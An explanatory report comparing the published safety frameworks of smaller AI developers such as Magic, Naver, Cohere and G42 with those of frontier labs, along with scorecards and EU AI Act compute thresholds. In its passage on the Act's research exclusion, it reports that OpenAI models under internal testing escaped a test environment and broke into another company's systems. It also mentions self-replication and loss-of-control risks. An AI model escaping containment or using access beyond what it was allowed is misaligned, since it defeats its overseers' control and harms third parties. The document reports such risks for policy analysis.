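# Safety frameworks at small and mid-sized AI developers

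## What a safety framework is and which developers count as small

A safety framework is an AI developer's published account of how it will test its models for severe risks, how it will protect those models, and when it will decide not to build or release one. These risks are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies are frontier labs, which train models at or near the most capable level in the world, and they employ specialists to carry out these policies.

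Many other companies train or adapt general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) with far fewer people and far less money or computing power. They can publish the same kind of document, and some have. It is less clear which promises such a company can keep, and this depends partly on the sense in which it is small.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a stated ability, the developer will have a stated protection in place or else stop the model's release or development. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and includes a typical example from OpenAI. The trigger is a model that gives a novice with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat,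 beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A second, higher trigger is a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whether or not it plans to release it.

A rule like this takes a lot of work. The company first needs a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what route, and which step the AI would make easier. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is the ability it will watch for. Nobody can safely observe whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so the company picks tests that measure the ability indirectly. If the scores are high enough, it adds safeguards and then has to judge whether they are sufficient.

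The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large developers, separates two decisions in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. An "enabling capability threshold" marks the point at which a model could contribute to extreme harm if released without extra protection. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the company may train or deploy the model with protections in place. A company can tie the first threshold to a test score, but the second depends on judgement about how well the safeguards will work and how well society could absorb a failure.

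Both decisions need a baseline, and developers disagree about which to use. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of 2021. The alternative is to measure the risk a model adds to whatever is already available. For a company behind the frontier, this choice can determine the outcome, because the same model might give a novice a lot of help by the standard of 2021 and almost none beyond what anyone can download today. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the second approach invites "risk creep", in which each release is used to justify the next. It also notes that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict.

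The conditional form is attractive to a small company because it postpones the expense of building safeguards. A developer whose models are well below the trigger does not need safeguards for abilities those models lack, but it does need to know that they are below the trigger, and finding that out also costs money.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI followed with a test version of its own before the end of the year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and the UK government added their names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025. The original sixteen included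 Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and much smaller firms such as Cohere, Inflection AI and Mistral AI.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they are not to develop or deploy the model. They also promise to assign "sufficient resources" to the work, to be publicly transparent about it within limits, and to explain what role outsiders play.

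The agreement is voluntary and applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders can reasonably argue that the promises do not yet apply to it. A specialised biology model falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. METR identifies nine recurring components and counts how many of the twelve frameworks contain each.

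| Component | What the company states | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will prevent theft of the model itself | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will limit misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
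| Full elicitation | That testers will try to draw out the model's full ability | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company oversees the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy itself may change | 12 |

"Weights" in the second row, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The components that all twelve frameworks share are ones a company can promise in fairly general terms. Elicitation, the least common component, takes skilled staff and time, and a test without it may understate what a model can do. Three of the twelve have no capability thresholds, so they lack the "if" part of the if-then rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for companies to adapt, also has headings for incident response and record keeping.

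### Four measures of size

A developer can be small in staff, in revenue, in the computing power it uses for training, or in the capability of its models. Developers are surprisingly often small by one of these measures but not by another.

European law measures the first two. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats smaller companies more lightly in places, and amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have changed which companies count as smaller. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the next class up, small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs). Both definitions take their size thresholds from European Commission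 recommendations. The SME thresholds are in the Commission's *User guide to the SME Definition* (2020), and the SMC thresholds are in its *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | under 10 | up to €2m | up to €2m |
| Small | under 50 | up to €10m | up to €10m |
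| Medium-sized | under 250 | up to €50m | up to €43m |
| Small mid-cap (SMC) | under 750 | up to €150m | up to €129m |

The first three rows are the SMEs. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) sets out a wider definition of SMC, with limits of 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. That definition belongs to a separate package that amends other laws, including the data protection regulation. The AI Act keeps the 750-person version.

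Because the table joins the two financial ceilings with "or", a company may exceed one of them and keep its status, though it must stay within the staff limit. Some heavily funded AI startups can therefore count as small. Discovery Loop, an American company founded in August 2026 to build AI for science and engineering, may be one. In *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), its chief executive reports a team of 43 people and $1.2 billion in new capital. That capital puts its balance sheet at many times any ceiling in the table, but a company only a few months old probably has little turnover. If its turnover stays under €10 million, Discovery Loop meets the size limits for a "small" enterprise.

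Ownership could change the result. An investor that holds 25% or more of a company normally becomes its "partner", and a proportional share of the partner's staff and finances counts towards the limits. A venture capital fund can hold more than 25% without becoming a partner, provided it does not control the company. Alphabet, Google's parent, took part in Discovery Loop's funding round. A 25% stake would immediately end the company's small status, but a stake of a few percent would not affect it.

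So a developer's legal class is weak evidence of whether it can afford safety work. Dean writes that the company already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". A company with 43 staff and that much money may lack people to run an evaluation programme, but it can hire them or pay someone else to run it. A company with 200 staff and thin margins may not be able to afford either option.

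Training compute, the third measure, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active ones count.

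Trinity Large, a model from the San Francisco company Arcee AI, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Training it on 10 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. If all 400 billion parameters were active, the same run would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

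Lawmakers like compute because a company can estimate it before training, without testing what the model can do. But it is a rough guide to danger, and probably getting rougher. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Training totals do not include the compute used to produce answers.

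The last measure, capability, matters most for severe risk and is the hardest to establish. It has little to do with headcount. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, about four months behind the best closed ones. A company of five people can therefore offer a model with abilities that only the leading labs had about four months earlier.

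### Three kinds of small developer

Some small companies, such as Arcee, train their own general-purpose models from scratch, though these models are less capable than those at the frontier. Arcee had $30 million in the bank when it decided to do this, and it says all its 2025 models cost about $20 million in total, including salaries. Investors have since valued it at more than $1 billion. A company like this knows what data and how much compute went into its model, controls the model at every stage, and can test it before anyone else has a copy. It also has no upstream developer to rely on, so it has to arrange any testing itself.

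Before that, Dina reports, Arcee adapted existing models. This second kind of business takes another company's open-weight model and trains it further for some purpose. Such a developer may be tiny when measured by its own compute, but its product gets most of its capability from the original model and may be close to the frontier. The developer can use the original developer's test results, if there are any, but its own training may have raised a dangerous ability or weakened a safeguard, so it needs to find out how much difference its changes made.

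The third kind of developer builds a specialised model, such as one trained on protein or genetic data to design new molecules. General measures of capability are nearly useless here, because the model may be unable to hold a conversation and still be better than any chatbot at one step of designing a pathogen. Thresholds about giving advice to novices also fit it badly, since its likely users are experts. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is unusual in mentioning such biological design tools in its framework, and it acknowledges that there is less research on how to evaluate them, according to METR's excerpts.

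A company can belong to more than one of these groups, or move between them as Arcee did. Its framework then has to fit the model it is about to release, since a test suited to a chatbot is of little use for evaluating a model that designs proteins.

### When a pledge is credible

The existing frameworks do not set a high standard to copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would decide or check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Most of these companies are far richer than the developers considered here, so a lack of money cannot fully explain the low scores.

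Four tests help to judge a pledge. The first is whether it is specific enough that a reader can tell what would break it. xAI's policy fails this test where it describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", because nothing the company did would contradict that. The second is whether the company has the money and staff time to do what it promises every time the promise applies. Frontier labs can mostly take this for granted. A small developer may well fail this test before the others, particularly if it has copied a larger company's document.

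Next, someone outside the company should be able to observe whether it has done what it said. The Seoul text has a similar provision, that it should be possible to assess whether a developer's model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't specify who should do the assessing. Lastly, the company should face some consequence if it breaks the pledge.

A promise to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate before release" is affordable, since almost anything would satisfy it, but it is too vague for outsiders to check. A company could instead promise to run a named biology test on every model before publishing the weights, post the score on the day of release, and withhold the weights of any model that scores above a stated threshold until an outside biologist has reviewed it. This promise is specific, and anyone can see whether the score was posted. Once the weights are public, a sceptic can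 also download them and repeat the test. The review is harder to observe than the score, unless the biologist is free to publish. Whether the company can afford the promise depends on the cost of the test and the biologist's fee.

A safety framework does not by itself impose a penalty on a developer that breaks it. Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking the framework breaks the law. A developer too small for that statute can still create consequences for itself, for instance by writing its commitments into customer contracts, which would give customers grounds to sue or leave if it broke them.

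## What small and mid-sized developers have published, compared with frontier labs

Four of the twelve published safety frameworks come from developers whose models trail the frontier: Magic, a San Francisco startup that builds coding models; Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses; G42; and Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine. G42 and Naver are small only as model developers, and both could give the work on their frameworks to lawyers, risk officers and an established board. A startup that copied those frameworks would have to fill these roles first.

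The four developers can be compared with three frontier labs using METR's company-by-company list of nine components that recur in safety frameworks. The entries reflect the policies as of December 2025, and Anthropic and Naver have since replaced theirs.

| Component | Magic | Naver | Cohere | G42 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
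| Model weight security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full elicitation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing of evaluations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
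| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A "yes" means only that the company addresses the subject, and some of the judgments were close. For example, Magic does not get a "yes" for halting deployment, although it makes safeguards a condition of wide release once its tests detect a dangerous ability. The first row matters most because it shows which companies built their policies around thresholds, as the frontier labs did. Magic and G42 did, while Naver's and Cohere's documents work quite differently.

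### Thresholds at Magic and G42

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that can copy themselves and keep themselves running, and "potentially" biological weapons. OpenAI tracks fewer risks, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and treats self-replication as a subject for research. Adding a risk to a list takes little work until the company has to test for it.

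For each risk, Magic describes a level of ability that would call for strong protection, and some descriptions are unusually concrete. One cyber example is a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either to find unknown software flaws or to break critical infrastructure. Another is a model that gives a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic calls these levels illustrative. It had not yet written detailed tests for them when it published the policy, but it promised to develop the tests with expert help before deploying frontier coding models.

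Magic uses a score on a public coding benchmark as the trigger for dangerous-capability testing. If its models pass that score before the tests are ready, the company will halt further development until they are. This is a good promise for a small company to make because it requires almost nothing while the models are weak, but later the company must either pay for the tests or stop development.

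Magic's policy is much vaguer about safeguards. Magic gives two examples, training its models to refuse harmful requests and screening their outputs, and says it will publish the full set later. It will also add stronger security measures only once there is evidence that a model is proficient in one of the dangerous capabilities the policy lists. By METR's count, the policy doesn't commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities during testing, so a weak test could miss an ability the model has.

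Magic's oversight requires few resources and is fairly clear. The engineering team runs the benchmarks and must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes the threshold. A named staff member reports to the board every quarter on the models' scores and on progress in carrying out the policy. Magic may raise the threshold or change the benchmarks only with the board's approval and advice from outside security and safety experts.

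G42's framework looks more like a frontier lab's. It sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 must apply one of four levels of protection against misuse and one of four levels of security against theft. In its summary, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions, but not automated AI research, for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds.

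G42's halting rule requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. The separate requirement for security makes sense because a thief can steal a model that the company has never released.

G42 is the only one of the four to commit to elicitation. It says its evaluators will use fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating a model. It may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. This is sensible for a regional developer, because a safety test in English could miss what such a model does in its main language. Before this testing, G42 applies a less demanding rule. It can presume that a model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on open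 benchmarks than an outside model already known to be below it.

Some of the promises look too ambitious. The second of G42's four security levels already requires that theft be "highly unlikely" even by a state-sponsored group. Google DeepMind recommends its highest security level only for models that could automate its own AI research, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together. The goals METR quotes for G42's third and fourth levels are nearly identical. Both require security that resists concerted, state-supported attempts at theft, so it is unclear what the fourth level would add.

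The framework also described an organisation that G42 had not yet built. The company planned to set up governance and basic security in the first six months, and to scale up its safeguards, adversarial testing and monitoring in the next six. In a press release, G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report. Its governance board has four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Staffing this board is a modest commitment for a company of G42's size, but it would involve a tenth of the staff at a 40-person startup.

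### Naver's two frameworks

Naver (2024) divided AI risk into "loss of control" and "misuse". It defined loss of control as AI systems causing the severe disempowerment of the human species. This is a graver risk than any in G42's or Cohere's framework. To monitor it, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. It suggested computing power as one indicator of such a rise.

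These tests may never have applied to Naver's own models. Naver sorted AI into three classes. "Frontier" systems have the highest capabilities that exist or will exist in the next few years. For the class below, "hyper-scale", Naver listed the evaluation cycle as "non-existent". The framework doesn't assign Naver's HyperCLOVA X models to either class, so Naver could decide that they were hyper-scale and needed no loss-of-control tests.

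For misuse, Naver used a grid that sorted systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high). Its example of a dangerous special purpose was biochemical weapons. A general-purpose system with a low need could be deployed with monitoring, while one with a high need had to wait for more safeguards. A special-purpose system with a low need could go only to authorised users. For a special-purpose system with a high need, the rule was "Do not deploy AI systems".

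That last rule is clear, but the framework has no test or score to separate a low need from a high one, so Naver could always avoid the forbidden cell by judging the need to be low. The 2024 framework also does not cover protecting model weights from theft. Its decision process was more developed. A cross-team group discussed risks, a working group chose which to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

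Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, replaced this scheme. It focuses more on services, such as AI search and shopping assistants, than on models. Naver argues that the same model can carry different risks in different services, and that many services now combine its own models with other companies'. Reviewing each model separately would miss risks that come from the combination.

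The new framework is meant to protect three things: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Each can be at risk for users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem", which makes nine categories of risk. Another grid sets the response according to a service's domain, scope and likely impact. The most sensitive domain is high-impact AI, as defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026.

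Naver's framework no longer includes loss of control, the quarterly tests of frontier systems, or the "do not deploy" cell. Naver now promises an impact assessment before launching its riskiest services and further safety evaluations afterwards. Help with a biological weapon would presumably count as a danger to the public's physical safety, but Naver does not mention biological weapons or set a capability threshold for them.

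Naver does now have dedicated safety staff. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center to support and review the work of its product teams, though the board keeps the final decision. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reports that Naver applied the new review process to a product called AI Tab at every stage from design to launch. Because Naver mostly runs consumer services, the new approach may well prevent more ordinary harm than the 2024 version did, but it barely covers severe risks. Naver could have kept the old tests, with little added burden, in a clause that took effect only if its models approached the frontier.

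### Why Cohere leaves out severe risks

Cohere (2025) openly declines to build its framework around catastrophic risks. It considers two sources of harm: malicious use, and harmful outputs in ordinary use. Its four worked examples are a hiring tool that discriminates when summarising CVs, code with security holes, sexual material involving children, and malware. Cohere rates each for likelihood and severity inside a business. It rates malware high to very high in severity but low in likelihood, reasoning that employers typically control what staff do with company tools. It accepts that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

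Cohere says it leaves out autonomy, self-replication and radiological and nuclear weapons because studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack a clear threat model or developed empirical methods. On biological weapons, it objects that existing research covers mainly access to information and leaves out the other steps an attacker must complete. It adds that researchers had not systematically compared language models with other sources such as the internet. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and said when announcing the framework that it was "not focused on speculative risks" (Cohere, 2025).

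The complaint about biological research was fair. A model that recites textbook facts may be no help to someone who cannot carry out the laboratory work. But other developers were already trying to address it. METR describes trials in which Anthropic assessed how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices. OpenAI had concluded that some of its models, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

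Weak evidence about a severe risk is also a poor reason to have no plan for it. Cohere's argument is about the state of the research, so it would apply just as well to a far more capable Cohere model. If Cohere had instead argued that its models were too weak to be dangerous, others could have tested that claim.

Cohere's release rule has a similar flaw. The company considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched, and it calls this its "bright line". The rule takes few resources to apply and is easy to understand. It works for a property such as biased output, where the company wants each version to be at least as good as the last, but not for dangerous capabilities, because a model that has become much better at writing malware has not regressed. The rule would also let a fault in one version persist in the next.

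Much of the rest is ordinary software security, which is a strength for a small company. Cohere has independent testers try to break into its model containers before significant releases, pays people who find vulnerabilities, and aligns its controls with SOC 2 Type II, a widely used auditing standard. Business customers already know how to check these measures. Cohere's chief scientist decides when a product is ready, under authority delegated by the chief executive. But many customers run Cohere's models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see what they do and leaves the monitoring to them.

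### How SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks

METR's table doesn't distinguish detailed commitments from vague ones on the same subject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does, giving a company a higher score for writing "we will" than for "we may consider". Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion and published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

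The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and where it sets its thresholds. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
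|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
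| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

All twelve developers share some gaps. None commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it has not already listed, or promises not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. They also set no measurable targets for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). A small developer that did any of these things would be ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI on that point.

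The small developers' few high marks are mostly for things that are easy to write down. Naver scored 90% for saying how often it would test, close to Anthropic's 100%, though Naver has since dropped that commitment. Cohere had the top mark for ranking harms by likelihood and severity. G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, including the implausible promise about state-sponsored thieves. Cohere scored zero for its capability testing, and Naver scored zero for security measures. None of the four got more than 25% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short, although Magic and G42 both say plainly that they would stop. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got 50% for their halting policies.

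Governance has the largest gap between best existing practice and the median, so a company could gain most there by copying others. But several governance criteria depend on posts that a small company is unlikely to have, such as a dedicated executive risk officer or an internal audit team. Most of the large companies don't document having them either, and the median score for a risk officer is zero. A developer with 40 staff probably can't reach the overall ceiling of 54%, but it could score well above 8% or 11%.

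SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, against aspirational criteria, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it manages a third of its risks. A careful company with a thin document would score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. The researchers also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. A company could set a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model and still earn marks for having one.

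The choice of evidence can change the ranking a lot. Meta ranks slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here because its framework has more explicit commitments. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

The scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released a third version in February 2026, and METR's index of policies now lists version 3.1. Naver's score is for a framework that is no longer in force.

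### What G42's rank shows about size

G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, partly because SaferAI helped to write its framework. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a developer can write a good framework without having frontier models. The study discloses SaferAI's role twice in footnotes, and G42 credits both SaferAI and METR. So both of the comparisons used here come from organisations that worked on one of the frameworks they compare.

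A company that gets drafting help from the people who later grade its work will tend to cover the subjects they think important, in terms they recognise, so G42's rank is weak evidence of what a developer would produce without that help. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone scored G42 generously, and readers can check SaferAI's published reasons against the text.

G42's rank also depends heavily on governance. It averages about 20% on the other three dimensions, which would put it fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its 38% for governance lifts it to third. Governance is where a large company has the biggest advantage over a startup, because it can name a general counsel and a head of technology risk who already work there.

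Scores in the rest of the table do not simply rise with company size either. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, among the richest companies in the world, scored between 16% and 18%. Magic, Naver and Cohere took the last three places, and Naver is a large company. Commitment to the subject seems to matter at least as much as money. Cohere came last partly because it had decided that its framework would not cover most of what SaferAI was looking for.

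Many of the criteria also take little work to meet. xAI defined the harm it wants to prevent from misuse as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which helped it earn one of the better scores for defining acceptable risk. Meta earned credit for describing specific ways an attacker might use a model. A small developer could write both kinds of statement in a few days with an expert's help. Security is harder for a small developer. Amazon had the highest score for its security measures, with nearly three pages of detail about infrastructure that it already owns and sells to others.

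### Signatories that published nothing

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Mistral AI in Paris; MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI in China; Inflection AI in the United States; and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi. The remaining two had published other documents. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

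Their deadline was the French summit in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which dates from February 2026 or later, lists the same six. It adds that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Neither source covers the later months of 2026, so some of the six may have published frameworks since.

By a rough count, ten of the twenty signatories are small or mid-sized as model developers. Four of those ten had published a safety framework, compared with eight of the other ten. The effort of writing one can't explain much of the difference, since Naver's 2024 framework is only a few pages long. A possible reason is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, so a company with weaker models has an excuse to wait.

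Releasing open-weight models may also discourage some developers from publishing frameworks. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu have all published model weights, and the frameworks described above contain little they could copy. Magic notes that its main safeguards generally work only while its models remain securely in its possession. An open-weight developer gives up that possession when it releases the weights, so it would need to do most of its safety work beforehand. None of the four small developers has published a detailed example of how to do this.

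Some well-funded newer labs did not sign the Seoul commitments, including Reflection AI, which aims to build open-weight models; Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati; and Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Two of the three did not exist at the time, and none of them would break a Seoul commitment by not publishing a framework. METR's list from the end of 2025 includes no framework from any of them, though they may have published one since.

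Companies that did publish have not always kept their policies up to date. In the same list, METR gives revision dates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42 each had a single version. Naver has since replaced its framework, while Cohere's website still described its own as the first published version in December 2026. METR's list shows no revision or withdrawal by Magic or G42 up to the end of 2025.

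A revision can also weaken a policy. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and its cyber test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. SaferAI researchers point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakening of the policy. Anthropic already promises a public change log, and a company of any size could keep one.

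## Which laws reach a small developer

Some legal duties apply to a developer whether or not it signed the voluntary Seoul commitments. The EU's AI Act covers almost every company that offers a language model in Europe, however few people it employs. Most of these companies only have to document the model and its training data. A much smaller group, defined mainly by training compute, must also address severe risks. California, New York and South Korea set their compute thresholds ten times higher, and the two American states add a revenue threshold for their main duties. A typical small developer therefore has to follow the EU's documentation rules, but none of these laws requires it to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

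### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company can't easily tell whether its model meets that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. The Commission treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

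An earlier draft proposed a lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that its example models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative, because universities and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The final limit is roughly the compute used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the limit and another 126 that might be.

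A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23 FLOP. A model that designs proteins and generates neither language nor images most likely falls outside these rules. It also falls outside the Seoul commitments.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) calls this a structural gap. Its example is the models that OpenAI was still testing internally in July 2026 when they escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. However, the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product the company supplies to others.

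A developer outside the EU has the same duties as one inside if it offers its model there. It can avoid them by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU. But if a European startup builds a product on the model anyway, the startup becomes the model's legal provider. A small company should check whether a foreign open-weight model excludes the EU before building on it, because it could inherit duties for a model it did not train.

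### When the Act presumes systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This presumption puts the model in the systemic-risk tier. The developer must estimate the compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

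The European Commission accepts any reasonable estimation method that is accurate to within 30%. A developer whose estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24 therefore can't be sure that it is under the threshold. The estimate must include later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer threw away. It may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments.

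A developer may also leave the training of a larger "parent" model out of its compute total when it trains its own model on the parent's outputs, a technique called distillation. This matters because distillation can give a small model abilities that would otherwise have taken far more training. Suppose a developer generates 100 billion tokens of private training data with a parent that uses 400 billion parameters for every token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP to its total. Training the parent could easily have taken several hundred times as much.

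The earlier formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives the tier for most language models. The Commission offers it for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula, following the Commission's more general rule of counting the operations actually performed.

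| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| 70 billion, dense | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| 400 billion, dense | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Systemic risk (presumed) |
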